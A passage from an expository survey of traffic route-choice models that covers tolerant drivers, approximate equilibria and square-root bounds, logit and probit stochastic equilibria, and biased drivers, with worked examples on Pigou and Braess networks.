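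Di estimated each group's threshold as a percentage of the commute. By inspection, the threshold was 10% for former users, and 17 of the 18 who could save more than that switched. It was 14% for the others, but this figure rests on five people who could save more than that, four of whom switched. A statistical model that allowed for errors in perceived savings gave former users a tolerance of 8.9%, but its confidence interval, from 1.1% to 53.8%, is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

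That figure may belong to the other group, because Di's table probably has its two labels reversed. The table's coefficients imply that, for a saving of 10%, about 47% of former users and about 92% of other commuters would switch, but the counts strongly suggest that former users were more likely to switch.

Di's measure of the savings is also biased. For commuters who switched to the new bridge, Di could use the route they actually took. For those who stayed, a program had to search for the fastest route over the bridge, and this search again tends to pick routes whose times are underestimated. This exaggerates the savings those commuters gave up, and therefore their tolerance. The savings averaged only a minute and a half, so a small error matters.

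The equilibrium condition applies to every driver, so an average tolerance is not quite the right measure. One commuter did not switch routes despite an estimated saving of 25.2%. If all drivers share one tolerance, it has to be at least that large for the observed pattern to count as an equilibrium. A model can give different groups different tolerances, but then a planner has to estimate more of them from the same scarce data.

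### Small tolerances, large changes

The estimates do not establish whether tolerance is worth modelling. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) shows that if drivers accept routes 1% slower than the fastest, total travel time can change by much more than 1%.

Their first example is a chain of ten Pigou networks. Suppose each stage has one road that always takes six minutes and another that takes $6x$ minutes when a share $x$ of the traffic uses it. At user equilibrium, everybody takes the variable road at every stage, and the trip takes 60 minutes.

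If ten equal groups of drivers each take the constant road at a different stage, every variable road carries 90% of the traffic and takes 5.4 minutes. Each driver uses variable roads at the other nine stages, so the trip takes $9 \times 5.4 + 6 = 54.6$ minutes. The fastest route uses variable roads all the way and takes 54 minutes. Each driver therefore accepts a route 36 seconds, or about 1.1%, slower than the fastest, and everybody's trip is 9% shorter than at user equilibrium.

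The saving is so large because each driver gives way once and benefits nine times. It is less surprising when the tolerance is compared with the length of a single stage. There, a tolerance of 36 seconds cuts total travel time by 9%, as 0.1 hours did in Pigou's original network, but 36 seconds is 11% of a 5.4-minute trip. The chain makes the trip ten times as long and leaves the tolerance at 36 seconds, so the tolerance becomes a tenth as large relative to the trip, while the percentage saving stays the same.

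With $h$ stages instead of ten, the relative tolerance is $1/(h(h-1))$ and the proportional saving is $1/h - 1/h^2$. For long chains the saving is therefore close to the square root of the tolerance. Cheng and Jiang prove that this is about as far as it can go. Let $C(x)$ be total travel time at user equilibrium and $C(y)$ total travel time in any pattern within a relative tolerance of $\varepsilon$. If latency functions are polynomials of degree $d$ with no negative coefficients, then for small $\varepsilon$

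$$1 - \sqrt{d\varepsilon} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C(y)}{C(x)} \;\lesssim\; 1 + \sqrt{d\varepsilon},$$

with errors of order $\varepsilon$. The size of the network does not matter, nor does the number of origins and destinations. The table gives the limits from Cheng and Jiang's exact formulas for linear latencies and for planners' usual degree of four.

| Relative tolerance | Linear: largest cut | Linear: largest rise | Degree four: largest cut | Degree four: largest rise |
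|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 11% | 17% | 24% |
| 5% | 16% | 28% | 30% | 66% |
| 10% | 20% | 43% | 37% | 112% |

At tolerances like those Di estimated, the limits are too far apart to serve as a forecast. They are worst cases over all networks, and a particular city may be far from them. The best and worst patterns are also unlikely to arise by themselves. In the chain, for example, nothing leads drivers to form ten groups that take turns. Tolerance makes the pattern stable once it exists, which is why Cheng and Jiang present the possible cut as something a navigation app might bring about.

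### Why the limit is a square root

The argument for the largest cut is short when latencies are linear. Let $x_e$ be the traffic on road $e$ at user equilibrium, and let $y_e$ be the traffic on that road in the tolerant pattern.

1. Leave all drivers on their equilibrium routes, but charge them the travel times of the tolerant pattern. Total travel time falls from $C(x)$ to $\sum_e x_e\,\ell_e(y_e)$. Call the fall $T$, and let $t = T/C(x)$ be its share of the original total.
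2. Now move the drivers to the routes they take in the tolerant pattern, without changing the travel times again. The total rises by some amount $R$. Nobody's new route takes more than $1 + \varepsilon$ times as long as the old one, so $R \le \varepsilon\,(C(x) - T)$.
3. A large fall $T$ forces a large rise $R$. At equilibrium travel times, no rearrangement of drivers lowers the total, and it follows that $R \ge \sum_e (y_e - x_e)(\ell_e(y_e) - \ell_e(x_e))$. No term of this sum is negative. If the time on a road falls by a share $q$, linearity means that its traffic has fallen by at least the same share, so the road contributes at least $q^2$ times its equilibrium total. The average of squares is never less than the square of the average, and so $R \ge t^2\,C(x)$.
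4. Together these give $t^2 \le \varepsilon(1-t)$, so $t$ cannot be much more than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The new total is $C(x) - T + R$, which is at least $(1 - t + t^2)\,C(x)$.

In the chain of ten, the fall $T$ is six minutes per driver, from 60 to 54, and the rise $R$ is 0.6 minutes. So $t$ is 0.1, and $R$ is exactly $t^2 = 0.01$ of the original 60 minutes. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 1/90, so $\varepsilon(1-t)$ is also 0.01. Every step holds with equality, so no network with linear latencies can achieve more than a 9% cut at that tolerance.

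The third step uses the degree. On a road whose travel time rises with the fourth power of traffic, removing 1% of the traffic cuts the time by about 4%. Travel times can therefore fall a lot while few drivers have to accept a slower route. To find the largest rise, Cheng and Jiang fix a ratio between the two totals and calculate the smallest $R$ compatible with it. If that $R$ exceeds what the tolerance allows, no tolerant pattern can reach the ratio.

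Without the restriction to polynomials, latency functions can rise arbitrarily steeply. Cheng and Jiang show that total travel time in some networks can then fall almost to zero, however small the relative tolerance.

### Networks that limit the change

The limits can be lower in series-parallel networks, which are built from single roads by joining pieces end to end or side by side. Pigou's network is series-parallel, but Braess's is not. For series-parallel networks with a single origin and destination, Cheng and Jiang show that the largest cut in total travel time is about $h\varepsilon$, where the depth $h$ is the largest number of roads on any route. The largest rise is exactly $\varepsilon$, as Kleer and Schäfer had shown in 2017.

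The rise is limited because, whatever pattern drivers form, some route in a series-parallel network takes no longer than routes did at user equilibrium. Where the network divides, traffic cannot exceed its equilibrium level on all branches at once, so at least one route uses only branches where traffic is at or below that level. Drivers whose routes are within the tolerance of the fastest therefore take at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ longer than at equilibrium.

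The chain of ten is series-parallel with a depth of ten, and it is consistent with the smaller limit because the two limits coincide at a tolerance of 1/90. They separate as the tolerance shrinks. At 0.1%, the chain of ten allows a cut of about 1%, while some longer chain allows about 3%. For any given chain, the limit is proportional to the tolerance once the tolerance is small enough. It is proportional to the square root of the tolerance only when the chain gets longer as the tolerance falls.

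Outside series-parallel networks, a small tolerance can have a large effect even when routes are short. Cheng and Jiang build examples on the Braess graphs, a known family of larger versions of Braess's network. No route in these examples has more than three roads. One example, with 20 junctions and linear latencies, matches the chain, with a cut of 9% at a relative tolerance of 1/90. Another, with different latencies, allows a rise of 11% at a tolerance of 1/99, while the limit in a series-parallel network would be 1%.

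The smaller limits give little reassurance about city traffic, because street grids contain many copies of Braess's network. Even in a series-parallel network, the limit on the cut improves on the general one only when the tolerance is below about $d/h^2$. For routes of $h = 30$ roads and latencies of degree $d = 4$, that threshold is less than 0.5 per cent.

### Earlier bounds and simulated cities

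Before Cheng and Jiang, researchers had a bound that worked well for large tolerances but was loose for small ones. In 2011, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis found that, with linear latencies and a relative tolerance $\varepsilon$ of at most 100%, the total travel time of a tolerant pattern is at most $4(1+\varepsilon)/(3-\varepsilon)$ times the system optimum. User equilibrium is never better than the optimum, so the same factor bounds the ratio of a tolerant pattern's total travel time to that of user equilibrium. As the tolerance falls to zero, the factor falls only to 4/3, but the true ratio is 1 because drivers without any tolerance are at user equilibrium.

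Takalloo and Kwon defined the "price of satisficing" as the worst-case ratio of total travel time under a tolerant pattern to total travel time at user equilibrium. They asked whether a relative tolerance of, say, 1% is any worse than user equilibrium with 1% more traffic on every journey. When it is not, total travel time is at most $(1+\varepsilon)^{d+1}$ times its value at user equilibrium, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $d$ is the degree of the latency functions. For a tolerance of 1% and latencies of degree four, this is an increase of at most about 5%.

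The factor is exact for large tolerances. An example is a narrow ring road where travel time is proportional to the total traffic in both directions, and each driver wants to travel a third of the way round. If they all take the long way, each road carries twice the traffic and takes twice as long, and each trip covers twice as many roads, so trips take four times as long as they would if everyone took the short way. A driver who turned round would only halve their time, because the roads the other way are just as crowded, so drivers with a tolerance of 100% all stay on the long way.

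For small tolerances, Takalloo and Kwon needed an extra condition to prove the bound, roughly that travel times respond strongly enough to changes in traffic. In one of their examples, with two parallel roads, the price of satisficing stays below the bound even though no positive tolerance satisfies the condition. Some condition is still needed, because the bound fails in Cheng and Jiang's Braess networks. The rise there is 11% at a tolerance of 1/99, far above the 2% that $(1+\varepsilon)^2$ would permit, so these networks must violate Takalloo and Kwon's condition.

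Takalloo and Kwon also searched for bad patterns in two test networks with latencies of degree four. One has nine junctions, and the other is a simplified map of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 one-way roads. The worst patterns they found were much milder than the bound of $(1+\varepsilon)^5$ allows, and they judged the bound too large to be useful in realistic networks.

That is encouraging, but the search could only underestimate the worst case. It covered only the traffic patterns that arise when drivers misjudge the time on each road within fixed limits, and drivers who accept a good-enough route can also produce others. The solver could also stop at a local maximum, and it ran from only five starting points in each case. The true worst case in Sioux Falls lies between the search results and the theoretical limit.

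### What a tolerance in minutes can cost

When drivers' tolerance is an absolute amount of time, the ratio of total travel time to the minimum possible is no longer informative. Massicot and Langbort give an example with two roads that take $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^2$ hours regardless of traffic. Drivers with a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ hours may all take the slower road, which makes total travel time $1/\varepsilon$ times the minimum. For a tolerance of 0.01 hours, the ratio is 100, although nobody loses more than 36 seconds.

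They therefore measure the average excess time, which is the extra time per driver compared with user equilibrium. It never exceeds the tolerance on parallel roads or in any network where travel times do not depend on traffic. In some other networks it can, even though no driver is on a route more than $\varepsilon$ slower than the fastest.

Drivers can lose more time than they are willing to tolerate, as a Wheatstone network, which has the same shape as Braess's, shows. Each of its two outer routes has one road that takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the traffic uses it and one that always takes half an hour. A link in the middle takes no time and connects the two variable roads. At user equilibrium, half the traffic uses each outer route, nobody uses the link, and every trip takes an hour. If all the drivers use the link instead, both variable roads take an hour and the trip takes two.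 Either outer route would take 1.5 hours, so drivers with a tolerance of half an hour stay on the link. They lose an hour compared with the equilibrium because the traffic on the link has also made the outer routes half an hour slower.

These drivers are on a route that takes a third longer than the fastest one, and total travel time has doubled. This is the largest increase possible under Cheng and Jiang's formula for linear latencies with a tolerance of one third.

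Massicot and Langbort prove that for any road layout there is a constant $L$ such that the average excess time is at most $L\varepsilon$, plus a remainder that becomes negligible for small tolerances. The constant depends on the layout but not on the latency functions or the volume of traffic. By contrast, the worst-case price of anarchy depends on the latency functions and not on the layout.

No single constant covers all layouts. Massicot and Langbort join $N$ Wheatstone networks in a row and show that the constant is then at least $N$. In their example, some drivers cross only one of the networks and others travel the whole length. Suppose there are ten networks, and local drivers make up a fifth of the traffic in each. If the local drivers use the links and the through drivers divide evenly between the outer routes, the links are six minutes slower than the outer routes, so a tolerance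 of six minutes is enough to keep the local drivers there. An average over all drivers would hide how unevenly the two groups lose time compared with user equilibrium. Each local driver loses 12 minutes, while each through driver loses six minutes in every network, an hour in all, despite being on the fastest route available.

A limit proportional to the tolerance is consistent with Cheng and Jiang's square root because Massicot and Langbort fix the layout and then let the tolerance shrink, whereas Cheng and Jiang fix the tolerance and look for the worst network of any size. Massicot and Langbort's approach is the natural one for a planner with one city, but it requires knowing the constant, and nobody has a practical way to compute that for a real street network.

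### Braess's paradox with tolerant drivers

In the simple version of Braess's network described earlier, adding a link that takes no time to travel lengthens every trip from 1.5 hours to 2. When each network has a single user equilibrium, comparing total travel time with and without the link shows whether there is a paradox. Drivers' tolerance for slower routes gives each network a range of possible totals, and Di distinguishes planners by which totals they compare. A cautious planner sees a paradox if the worst total with the link is higher than the best total without it. An optimistic planner sees one only if the best total with the link is higher than the worst without it. A planner in between compares averages, but needs probabilities for the possible traffic patterns, which the model doesn't supply.

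For the same network with an absolute tolerance of $\varepsilon$ hours, drivers can split unevenly between the two routes when there is no link, and total travel time lies between 1.5 and $1.5 + \varepsilon^2/2$. With the link, the route that uses it is always the fastest, but up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the drivers can remain on each of the old routes. If $\varepsilon$ is at most half an hour, the total then lies between $1.5 + (1-2\varepsilon)^2/2$ and 2.

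| Absolute tolerance | Total travel time without the link | Total travel time with the link |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2 |
| 6 minutes | 1.5 to 1.505 | 1.82 to 2 |
| 20 minutes | 1.5 to 1.556 | 1.556 to 2 |
| 30 minutes | 1.5 to 1.625 | 1.5 to 2 |

Below 20 minutes, the link does harm whichever patterns form, so even the optimistic planner would not build it. Above 20 minutes, the ranges overlap, and the link may or may not do harm. At 30 minutes, drivers would be equally content to ignore the link altogether, as the system optimum requires, or to crowd onto it.

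The cautious planner compares the worst total travel time with the new road to the best total without it, and so sees a paradox at every tolerance in the table. This standard is too easily met. With two identical parallel roads, a tolerance of 0.1 hours lets total travel time vary between 0.5 and 0.505. Adding a third road so slow that nobody would take it doesn't change this range, but it would count as a paradox because the worst total with the road is still higher than the best total without it. Comparing worst with worst, or best with best, avoids this problem.

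By that comparison, tolerance can create a paradox that would not occur with perfectly rational drivers. In Massicot and Langbort's network, user equilibrium takes an hour with or without the link, since rational drivers gain nothing by using it. With a tolerance of half an hour, however, adding the link raises the worst total travel time from 1.125 to 2. Even with a tolerance of six minutes, a fifth of the drivers can settle on the link and raise the total to 1.12, compared with a worst total of 1.005 without it. A planner who tested the link with the standard model would have found that it made no difference to travel time.

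## Drivers who misjudge travel times

Tolerant drivers knowingly stay on a slower route, but others take one because they mistakenly believe it is the fastest. These mistakes can be random, with some drivers overestimating a road's travel time and others underestimating it. They can also be systematic, with most drivers erring in the same direction, for instance by exaggerating the risk of a jam on the motorway.

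### Random errors

Daganzo and Sheffi (1977), in *On Stochastic Models of Traffic Assignment*, extended Wardrop's criterion to drivers who make random errors in judging travel times. In a stochastic user equilibrium, no driver believes that switching routes would save time. Li, Wang and Nie (2023), in *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational*, recall one reason for the extension. Assuming that everybody takes the fastest route can make forecasts unrealistically sensitive to small differences in travel time. If one of two uncongested roads is a second faster, the forecast puts all the traffic on it.

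The most widely used version is the logit model. It sets the share of drivers who take route $P$ at

$$\frac{e^{-\theta\,\ell_P(f)}}{\sum_Q e^{-\theta\,\ell_Q(f)}},$$

where the sum covers all routes $Q$ between the same origin and destination, and $\theta$ measures how sensitive drivers are to differences in time. The formula follows if each driver's error on each route is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. The standard deviation of the errors is then about $1.28/\theta$, so a sensitivity of 10 per hour corresponds to a typical error of about 7.7 minutes. As $\theta$ falls to zero, the errors swamp any real difference and drivers divide evenly among the routes. As $\theta$ grows without limit, the errors vanish and traffic approaches user equilibrium.

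Like Wardrop's condition, the formula is circular. Guo, Yang and Liu (2010), in *Bounding the inefficiency of logit-based stochastic user equilibrium*, use a solution that Fisk published in 1980. The equilibrium is the pattern that minimises

$$\sum_e \int_0^{x_e}\ell_e(s)\,ds + \frac{1}{\theta}\sum_P f_P \ln f_P .$$

The first sum is Beckmann's potential, and the second is smallest when traffic spreads evenly over the routes. At the minimum, moving a few drivers from $P$ to $Q$ leaves the total unchanged to first order, so $\ell_P + \tfrac1\theta\ln f_P = \ell_Q + \tfrac1\theta\ln f_Q$, which rearranges into the logit formula. The second sum is also strictly convex, so there is exactly one equilibrium, and it fixes the number of drivers on each complete route. In the earlier example of a journey with two stages and two identical roads at each, user equilibrium did not determine how traffic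 divides among the four complete routes, whereas the logit model puts a quarter of it on each.

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) describes a closely related model from game theory. In a quantal response equilibrium, players are more likely to choose better strategies but don't always choose the best one, and they expect the same of the other players. With logit errors, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium (one where no player gains by changing strategy alone) as the errors vanish. The main difference is that McKelvey and Palfrey's games have a limited number of players, each of whom can affect the others, while a single driver in the traffic model affects nobody.

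### When random errors save time

With $\theta = 10$ per hour, the share $x$ of drivers who take the variable road in Pigou's network solves

$$x = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(1-x)}},$$

which gives $x \approx 0.84$. The variable road takes about 50 minutes, and total travel time is $x^2 + (1-x) \approx 0.86$, compared with 1 for perfectly rational drivers. Even the 16% who mistakenly chose the slower road travel no longer than they would at user equilibrium.

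Now suppose two roads never get congested, and one takes an hour while the other takes two. With $\theta = 1$ per hour, a share $1/(1+e)$, or 27%, of drivers take the slow road. Their mistakes raise total travel time from 1 to 1.27 without making anyone's trip faster.

A driver's mistake reduces total travel time if it saves other drivers more time than the mistaken driver loses. When a share $x$ of the traffic is on Pigou's variable road, a driver who leaves it for the constant road loses $1-x$ hours but saves the other drivers $x$ hours in total. The move therefore reduces total travel time as long as more than half the traffic is on the variable road. On uncongested roads, drivers don't delay each other, so a mistake only lengthens the mistaken driver's own trip.

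Random errors can also increase congestion. Suppose the variable road takes $0.8 + x$ hours and the constant road still takes one hour. At user equilibrium, 20% of drivers use the variable road and total travel time is 1. Random errors move traffic towards an even split, which here puts more drivers on the variable road. With $\theta = 10$, 29% take it and total travel time rises to about 1.03.

The tendency towards an even split also explains why complete ignorance works so well in Pigou's network. With $\theta = 0$, half the drivers take each road, which happens to be the system optimum. If there were three constant roads instead of one, only a quarter of the drivers would take the variable road, and total travel time would be about 0.81, still better than at user equilibrium but no longer optimal.

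Guo and colleagues bound the harm from logit errors. Total travel time is at most the price of anarchy times

$$1 + \frac{k}{\theta c},$$

where $c$ is the average travel time at the system optimum and $k$ depends on the number of routes $n$ through $k e^{k+1} = n-1$. On uncongested roads the price of anarchy is 1, so this factor is the whole bound. For two roads, $k$ is about 0.28, which makes the example with times of one and two hours almost the worst possible at that sensitivity. A slower second road would not do much more damage, because fewer drivers would mistake it for the faster one. If it took four hours, only 5% would choose it and total travel time would be 1.14.

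More routes give drivers more chances to err, but $k$ grows slowly, to 1.10 for ten routes and 4.42 for a thousand. Guo and colleagues construct a case with ten uncongested roads that reaches the bound. One road takes 1 unit of time, the other nine take 1.819 each, and the standard deviation of the errors is 0.5. Fewer than half the drivers choose the fast road, and total travel time is 1.429. With congestion, the bound is generally too high, because the worst case for selfishness and the worst case for error need not occur in the same network.

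The analysis so far treats the random term as a mistake. If it represents taste instead, the driver on the two-hour road may like the view. For this case, Guo and colleagues compare total perceived time, which is lower when drivers get routes they like. By that measure, the equilibrium on uncongested roads is already optimal. On congested roads with linear latencies, the loss is at most a quarter of the actual total travel time. The traffic is the same under both interpretations, so traffic counts cannot show whether there is a problem to fix.

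### Routes that overlap

The logit formula treats every route as a separate alternative, even if two of them are almost the same. Suppose a motorway and a valley road each take an hour, and the valley road splits in its last minute to pass either side of a village. If the map shows the split, there are three hour-long routes, and the model assigns a third of the drivers to each, which puts two thirds on the valley road. If the map omits the split, the model puts half the drivers on the valley road, even though nothing about the drivers has changed.

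This happens because the model assumes that errors on different routes are independent. But a driver who underestimates the 59 minutes shared by both versions of the valley road underestimates both routes. Daganzo and Sheffi proposed the probit model, which gives each road its own normally distributed error, so routes that share roads also share errors. Probit has no simple formula for the share of drivers on each route, so planners usually have to estimate the shares by simulating many random draws.

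Other fixes keep the logit formula but adjust for overlap between routes. Li and colleagues list C-logit, path-size logit and generalised nested logit. The first two reduce a route's share of traffic if it shares roads with others, while the third allows errors on similar routes to be correlated. Path-size logit multiplies each route's weight $e^{-\theta\ell_P}$ by a factor that counts a road shared by two routes as half a road for each. Each version of the valley route gets a factor of $\tfrac{59}{60}\times\tfrac12 + \tfrac1{60} \approx 0.508$, so the valley road as a whole gets 50.4% of the traffic, close to the sensible answer.

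Another weakness is that the logit formula depends only on differences in time. It predicts the same split between routes of 5 and 10 minutes as between routes of 120 and 125, although a five-minute difference is much easier to miss on a two-hour drive. A tolerance set in minutes differs from one set in per cent in the same way. Sun, Karwan and Kwon (2015), in *Incorporating Driver Behaviors in Network Design Problems*, mention a variant called weibit, which replaces the Gumbel distribution with a Weibull distribution. In its basic form, weibit makes the split depend on the ratio of the times.

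### Errors in a common direction

Models of systematic bias draw on several theories of how people handle uncertainty. In each model, drivers take the route with the shortest perceived travel time instead of the shortest actual one.

Risk aversion adds a penalty for unpredictability. In a model that Nikolova and Stier-Moses studied, a driver perceives a road as taking its average time plus $\gamma$ times its variance, where $\gamma$ measures how much the driver dislikes risk. Tang and colleagues' unpredictable road averages 20 minutes but takes an hour on one day a week. If it takes 10 minutes on the other four working days, the variance is 400 square minutes. With $\gamma = 0.01$ per minute, the driver perceives the road as taking 24 minutes and is indifferent between it and a road that always takes 24 minutes.

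Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, evaluates each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, such as the time a driver expects the trip to take. In the version that Sun and colleagues describe, a trip of $u$ minutes with reference point $u_0$ has the value

$$v(u) = \begin{cases}(u_0-u)^a & \text{if } u \le u_0,\\ -\eta\,(u-u_0)^b & \text{if } u > u_0,\end{cases}$$

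where $\eta$ is above 1 if losses hurt more than equal gains please. Take the same unpredictable road and the steady 24-minute one, and set $a = b = 1$ and $\eta = 2$. A driver who expects a 25-minute trip values the unpredictable road at $0.8\times15 - 0.2\times2\times35 = -2$ and the steady road at 1, and so takes the steady one. A driver who has allowed an hour cannot suffer a loss on either road. That driver values the unpredictable road at 40 and the steady one at 36, and takes the unpredictable one.

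According to prospect theory, people also give too much weight to small probabilities. A common formula turns a probability $p$ into a weight of $\exp(-(-\ln p)^\zeta)$. With $\zeta = 0.65$, a driver treats a 1% chance of a terrible jam like a chance of about 7%. Sun and colleagues cite a finding by Gao and colleagues that prospect theory is more accurate than expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. But its predictions depend heavily on the reference point, which researchers have fixed in advance, taken from surveys or calculated from the driver's desired chance of arriving on time.

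Regret models assume that drivers compare each route with the alternatives and mind where it falls short. For example, three routes might take 20, 30 and 40 minutes, with tolls that a driver values at 20, 10 and 0 minutes. Time and toll total 40 minutes on every route, so a rational driver is indifferent. If regret is the largest total shortfall against any one alternative, the driver takes the middle route, which falls short of each of the others by only 10 minutes. The fastest and toll-free routes fall short of each other by 20, the first in tolls and the second in time. If the toll-free route closes, the other two have equal regret. A route's regret therefore depends on which other routes exist, so it cannot be calculated by adding up a fixed amount for each road.

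### How much a bias can cost

Kleer and Schäfer (2016), in *The Impact of Worst-Case Deviations in Non-Atomic Network Routing Games*, model many such biases by assuming that drivers perceive the time on each road as somewhere between its actual value and $1+\beta$ times that value. The unpredictable road above, which takes 20 minutes on average and seems to take 24, corresponds to $\beta = 0.2$. The assumption also covers underestimates, because scaling all perceived times by the same factor doesn't change anyone's choice. If errors range from 10% too low to 10% too high, the ratio between the extremes is $1.1/0.9$, so $\beta$ is about 0.22.

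They then compare total actual travel time with the system optimum, a ratio that other researchers call the biased price of anarchy. For linear latencies, its worst-case value is

$$\frac{(1+\beta)^2}{\tfrac34+\beta}.$$

This is the familiar 4/3 when $\beta = 0$ and $1.44/0.95 \approx 1.52$ when $\beta = 0.2$. The proof extends the one for rational drivers. Let $x_e$ be the traffic that biased drivers produce on road $e$, $y_e$ the optimal traffic, $C$ the total actual travel time, and $\delta_e$ the extra time that drivers imagine.

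1. Every driver takes a route that seems fastest, so no rearrangement lowers the total at perceived times. It follows that $C(x) \le \sum_e \big(y_e\,\ell_e(x_e) + (y_e - x_e)\,\delta_e\big)$.
2. Where the optimum has at least as much traffic as the biased pattern, the term for that road is at most $(1+\beta)\,y_e\,\ell_e(y_e)$, because $\delta_e \le \beta\,\ell_e(x_e)$.
3. Where the optimum has less traffic, imagined delay only lowers the term, which is therefore at most $y_e\,\ell_e(x_e)$. With linear latencies, this exceeds $(1+\beta)\,y_e\,\ell_e(y_e)$ by at most $x_e\,\ell_e(x_e)/(4(1+\beta))$.
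4. Adding up the roads gives $C(x) \le (1+\beta)\,C(y) + C(x)/(4(1+\beta))$, which rearranges into the bound.

A version of Pigou's network reaches this bound. The variable road takes $1.2x$ hours, where $x$ is the fraction of drivers on it, and the constant road takes one hour, but drivers believe the constant road takes 1.2 hours. They all take the variable road and travel for 1.2 hours. At the optimum, about 42% of them would take it and the average travel time would be about 0.79 hours, so the ratio is 1.52.

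Some biases, such as regret, apply to whole routes rather than to separate roads. Risk aversion is another when drivers add a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance, because the standard deviations of independent roads do not sum to that of the route. Kleer and Schäfer give a weaker bound for these biases, which is $4(1+\beta)/(3-\beta)$ for linear latencies. This is the bound Christodoulou and colleagues found for tolerant drivers, with $\beta$ in place of the relative tolerance.

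| Largest overestimate ($\beta$) | Bias on each road | Older bound for bias on each road, $4(1+\beta)/3$ | Bias on whole routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 | 1.52 | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.67 | 4.00 |

To isolate the effect of the bias, Kleer and Schäfer also compare biased drivers with user equilibrium rather than the optimum. In the example above, total travel time at user equilibrium is 1, so the bias raises it by 20%. In a network with $n$ junctions, one origin and one destination, the fractional increase can be as large as $\beta \lceil (n-1)/2 \rceil$. With several origins and destinations, it can grow exponentially with the size of the network. These results allow latencies of any shape. For polynomial latencies of a fixed degree, Cheng and Jiang's limits for tolerant drivers do not depend on the size of the network. They apply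 here too, since a driver who overestimates by at most a fraction $\beta$ never takes a route more than that fraction slower than the fastest.

A bias large enough to do serious harm can instead reduce total travel time. Meir and Parkes (2016), in *Playing the Wrong Game*, examine pessimistic drivers, who plan as if traffic on every road were $\alpha$ times its actual level. For linear latencies and $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, total travel time is at most $4/(4\alpha-\alpha^2)$ times the optimum. This bound falls from 4/3 at $\alpha = 1$ to 1 at $\alpha = 2$, so drivers who expect twice the actual traffic produce the system optimum. A road with traffic $x$ takes $ax + b$, but these drivers expect it to take $2ax + b$. The extra $ax$ equals the delay that one more driver imposes on the others, so it affects their route choices as the optimal toll would.

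This pessimism can double the perceived time on a road, which corresponds to $\beta = 1$, where Kleer and Schäfer's worst case is 2.29. Pessimists avoid that worst case because they overestimate the time on congestible roads and stay away from them, whereas the drivers in the bad version of Pigou's network overestimate the time on the constant road and crowd onto the congestible one. Too much pessimism also does harm. Above $\alpha = 2$ the bound becomes $\alpha^2/(4\alpha-4)$, which returns to 4/3 at $\alpha = 4$ and then grows without limit.

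Meir and Parkes find a similar gain in a variant of Braess's network where the two variable roads take $x^2$ instead of $x$. Rational drivers all use the free link and travel for 2 hours. The optimum is about 1.23 hours, so the ratio is 1.63, the highest possible for quadratic latencies according to *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I*. Drivers who expect three times the actual traffic avoid the link and travel for 1.25 hours, within 2% of the optimum.

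### Drivers with different biases

Real traffic mixes cautious and careless drivers. Meir and Parkes show that in a series-parallel network where everyone makes the same journey, drivers never perceive a longer trip than they would if everyone shared their bias, whatever the others believe. A driver who judges travel times accurately is therefore never worse off than at user equilibrium, even if all the others badly misjudge them.

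Braess's network lacks this protection because a driver who takes the link uses both variable roads on one trip, and so slows drivers on both outer routes. Meir and Parkes measure this with the serial-parallel width, roughly the number of otherwise separate routes that a single driver can obstruct. The width is 1 for series-parallel networks and 2 for Braess's. In a network of width $k$, drivers of one type perceive a trip no longer than they would if there were $k$ times as much traffic, all of their type.

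Some bounds on total travel time depend on drivers' average bias, so a few extremely biased drivers can do only limited damage. For linear latencies, the bound is proportional to the network's width. Meir and Parkes have another bound that holds for any network shape, but it depends on the most biased drivers, however few they are. The bounds based on the average include large constant factors, so they are more useful for showing which factors matter than for forecasting traffic.

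*Path Deviations Outperform Approximate Stability in Heterogeneous Congestion Games* (Kleer and Schäfer, 2017) proves that when all drivers are alike, biases of up to a fraction $\beta$ on whole routes produce exactly the same traffic patterns as a relative tolerance of $\beta$. When drivers differ, tolerance allows more patterns, including worse ones.

Suppose three routes take 60, 66 and 78 minutes. Half the drivers accept a route up to 10% slower than the fastest and take the 66-minute route. The other half accept up to 30% and take the 78-minute route. Kleer and Schäfer's model of bias distorts travel times in the same way for all drivers, but more strongly for some. To keep the first group on the 66-minute route, the distortion must make the 60-minute route seem as slow as possible and leave the 66-minute route undistorted. But then the second group also sees that the 66-minute route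 is faster and leaves the 78-minute route. In series-parallel networks with these two groups, tolerance can raise total travel time by up to 20% over user equilibrium, and bias by at most 15%.

### Telling error from tolerance

Suppose a planner observes 84% of drivers on the variable road in Pigou's network, so the constant road is about ten minutes slower. A model in which drivers make random errors fits this observation perfectly if their sensitivity is about 10 per hour, and so does a model in which drivers tolerate slower routes if their tolerance is at least ten minutes.

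The logit and tolerance models give different predictions when the network changes. If an improvement cuts the constant road from 60 minutes to 54, the logit model predicts that the share on the variable road falls to 78%. With a tolerance of ten minutes, any share from 74% to 100% is an equilibrium, and the natural prediction is that nobody switches roads, because everybody was satisfied before the improvement and still is. If the improvement is later undone, the share predicted by the logit model returns to 84%, while tolerant drivers who did switch may stay on their new road.

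The reopening of the Minneapolis bridge was a test of this kind, and neither model fully explains the results. Random errors would explain why no single threshold separated the commuters who switched from those who stayed, but not why former users of the bridge switched more readily, because purely random errors don't depend on which routes a driver used before. Lima and colleagues' finding that a third of regular journeys used only one route also counts against errors that vary independently from day to day, though it is consistent with lasting errors, such as a fixed belief that the motorway is always jammed.

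Counts of how many drivers take each route are weaker evidence. Kleer and Schäfer's equivalence means that if drivers are alike, bias can also explain any pattern that a tolerance explains. Similarly, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that quantal response equilibrium with random errors can fit any behaviour in any game without further assumptions about the error distribution. A good fit supports the theory only if researchers fix that distribution beforehand, as in the logit model, and test the theory on conditions they did not use to estimate $\theta$.

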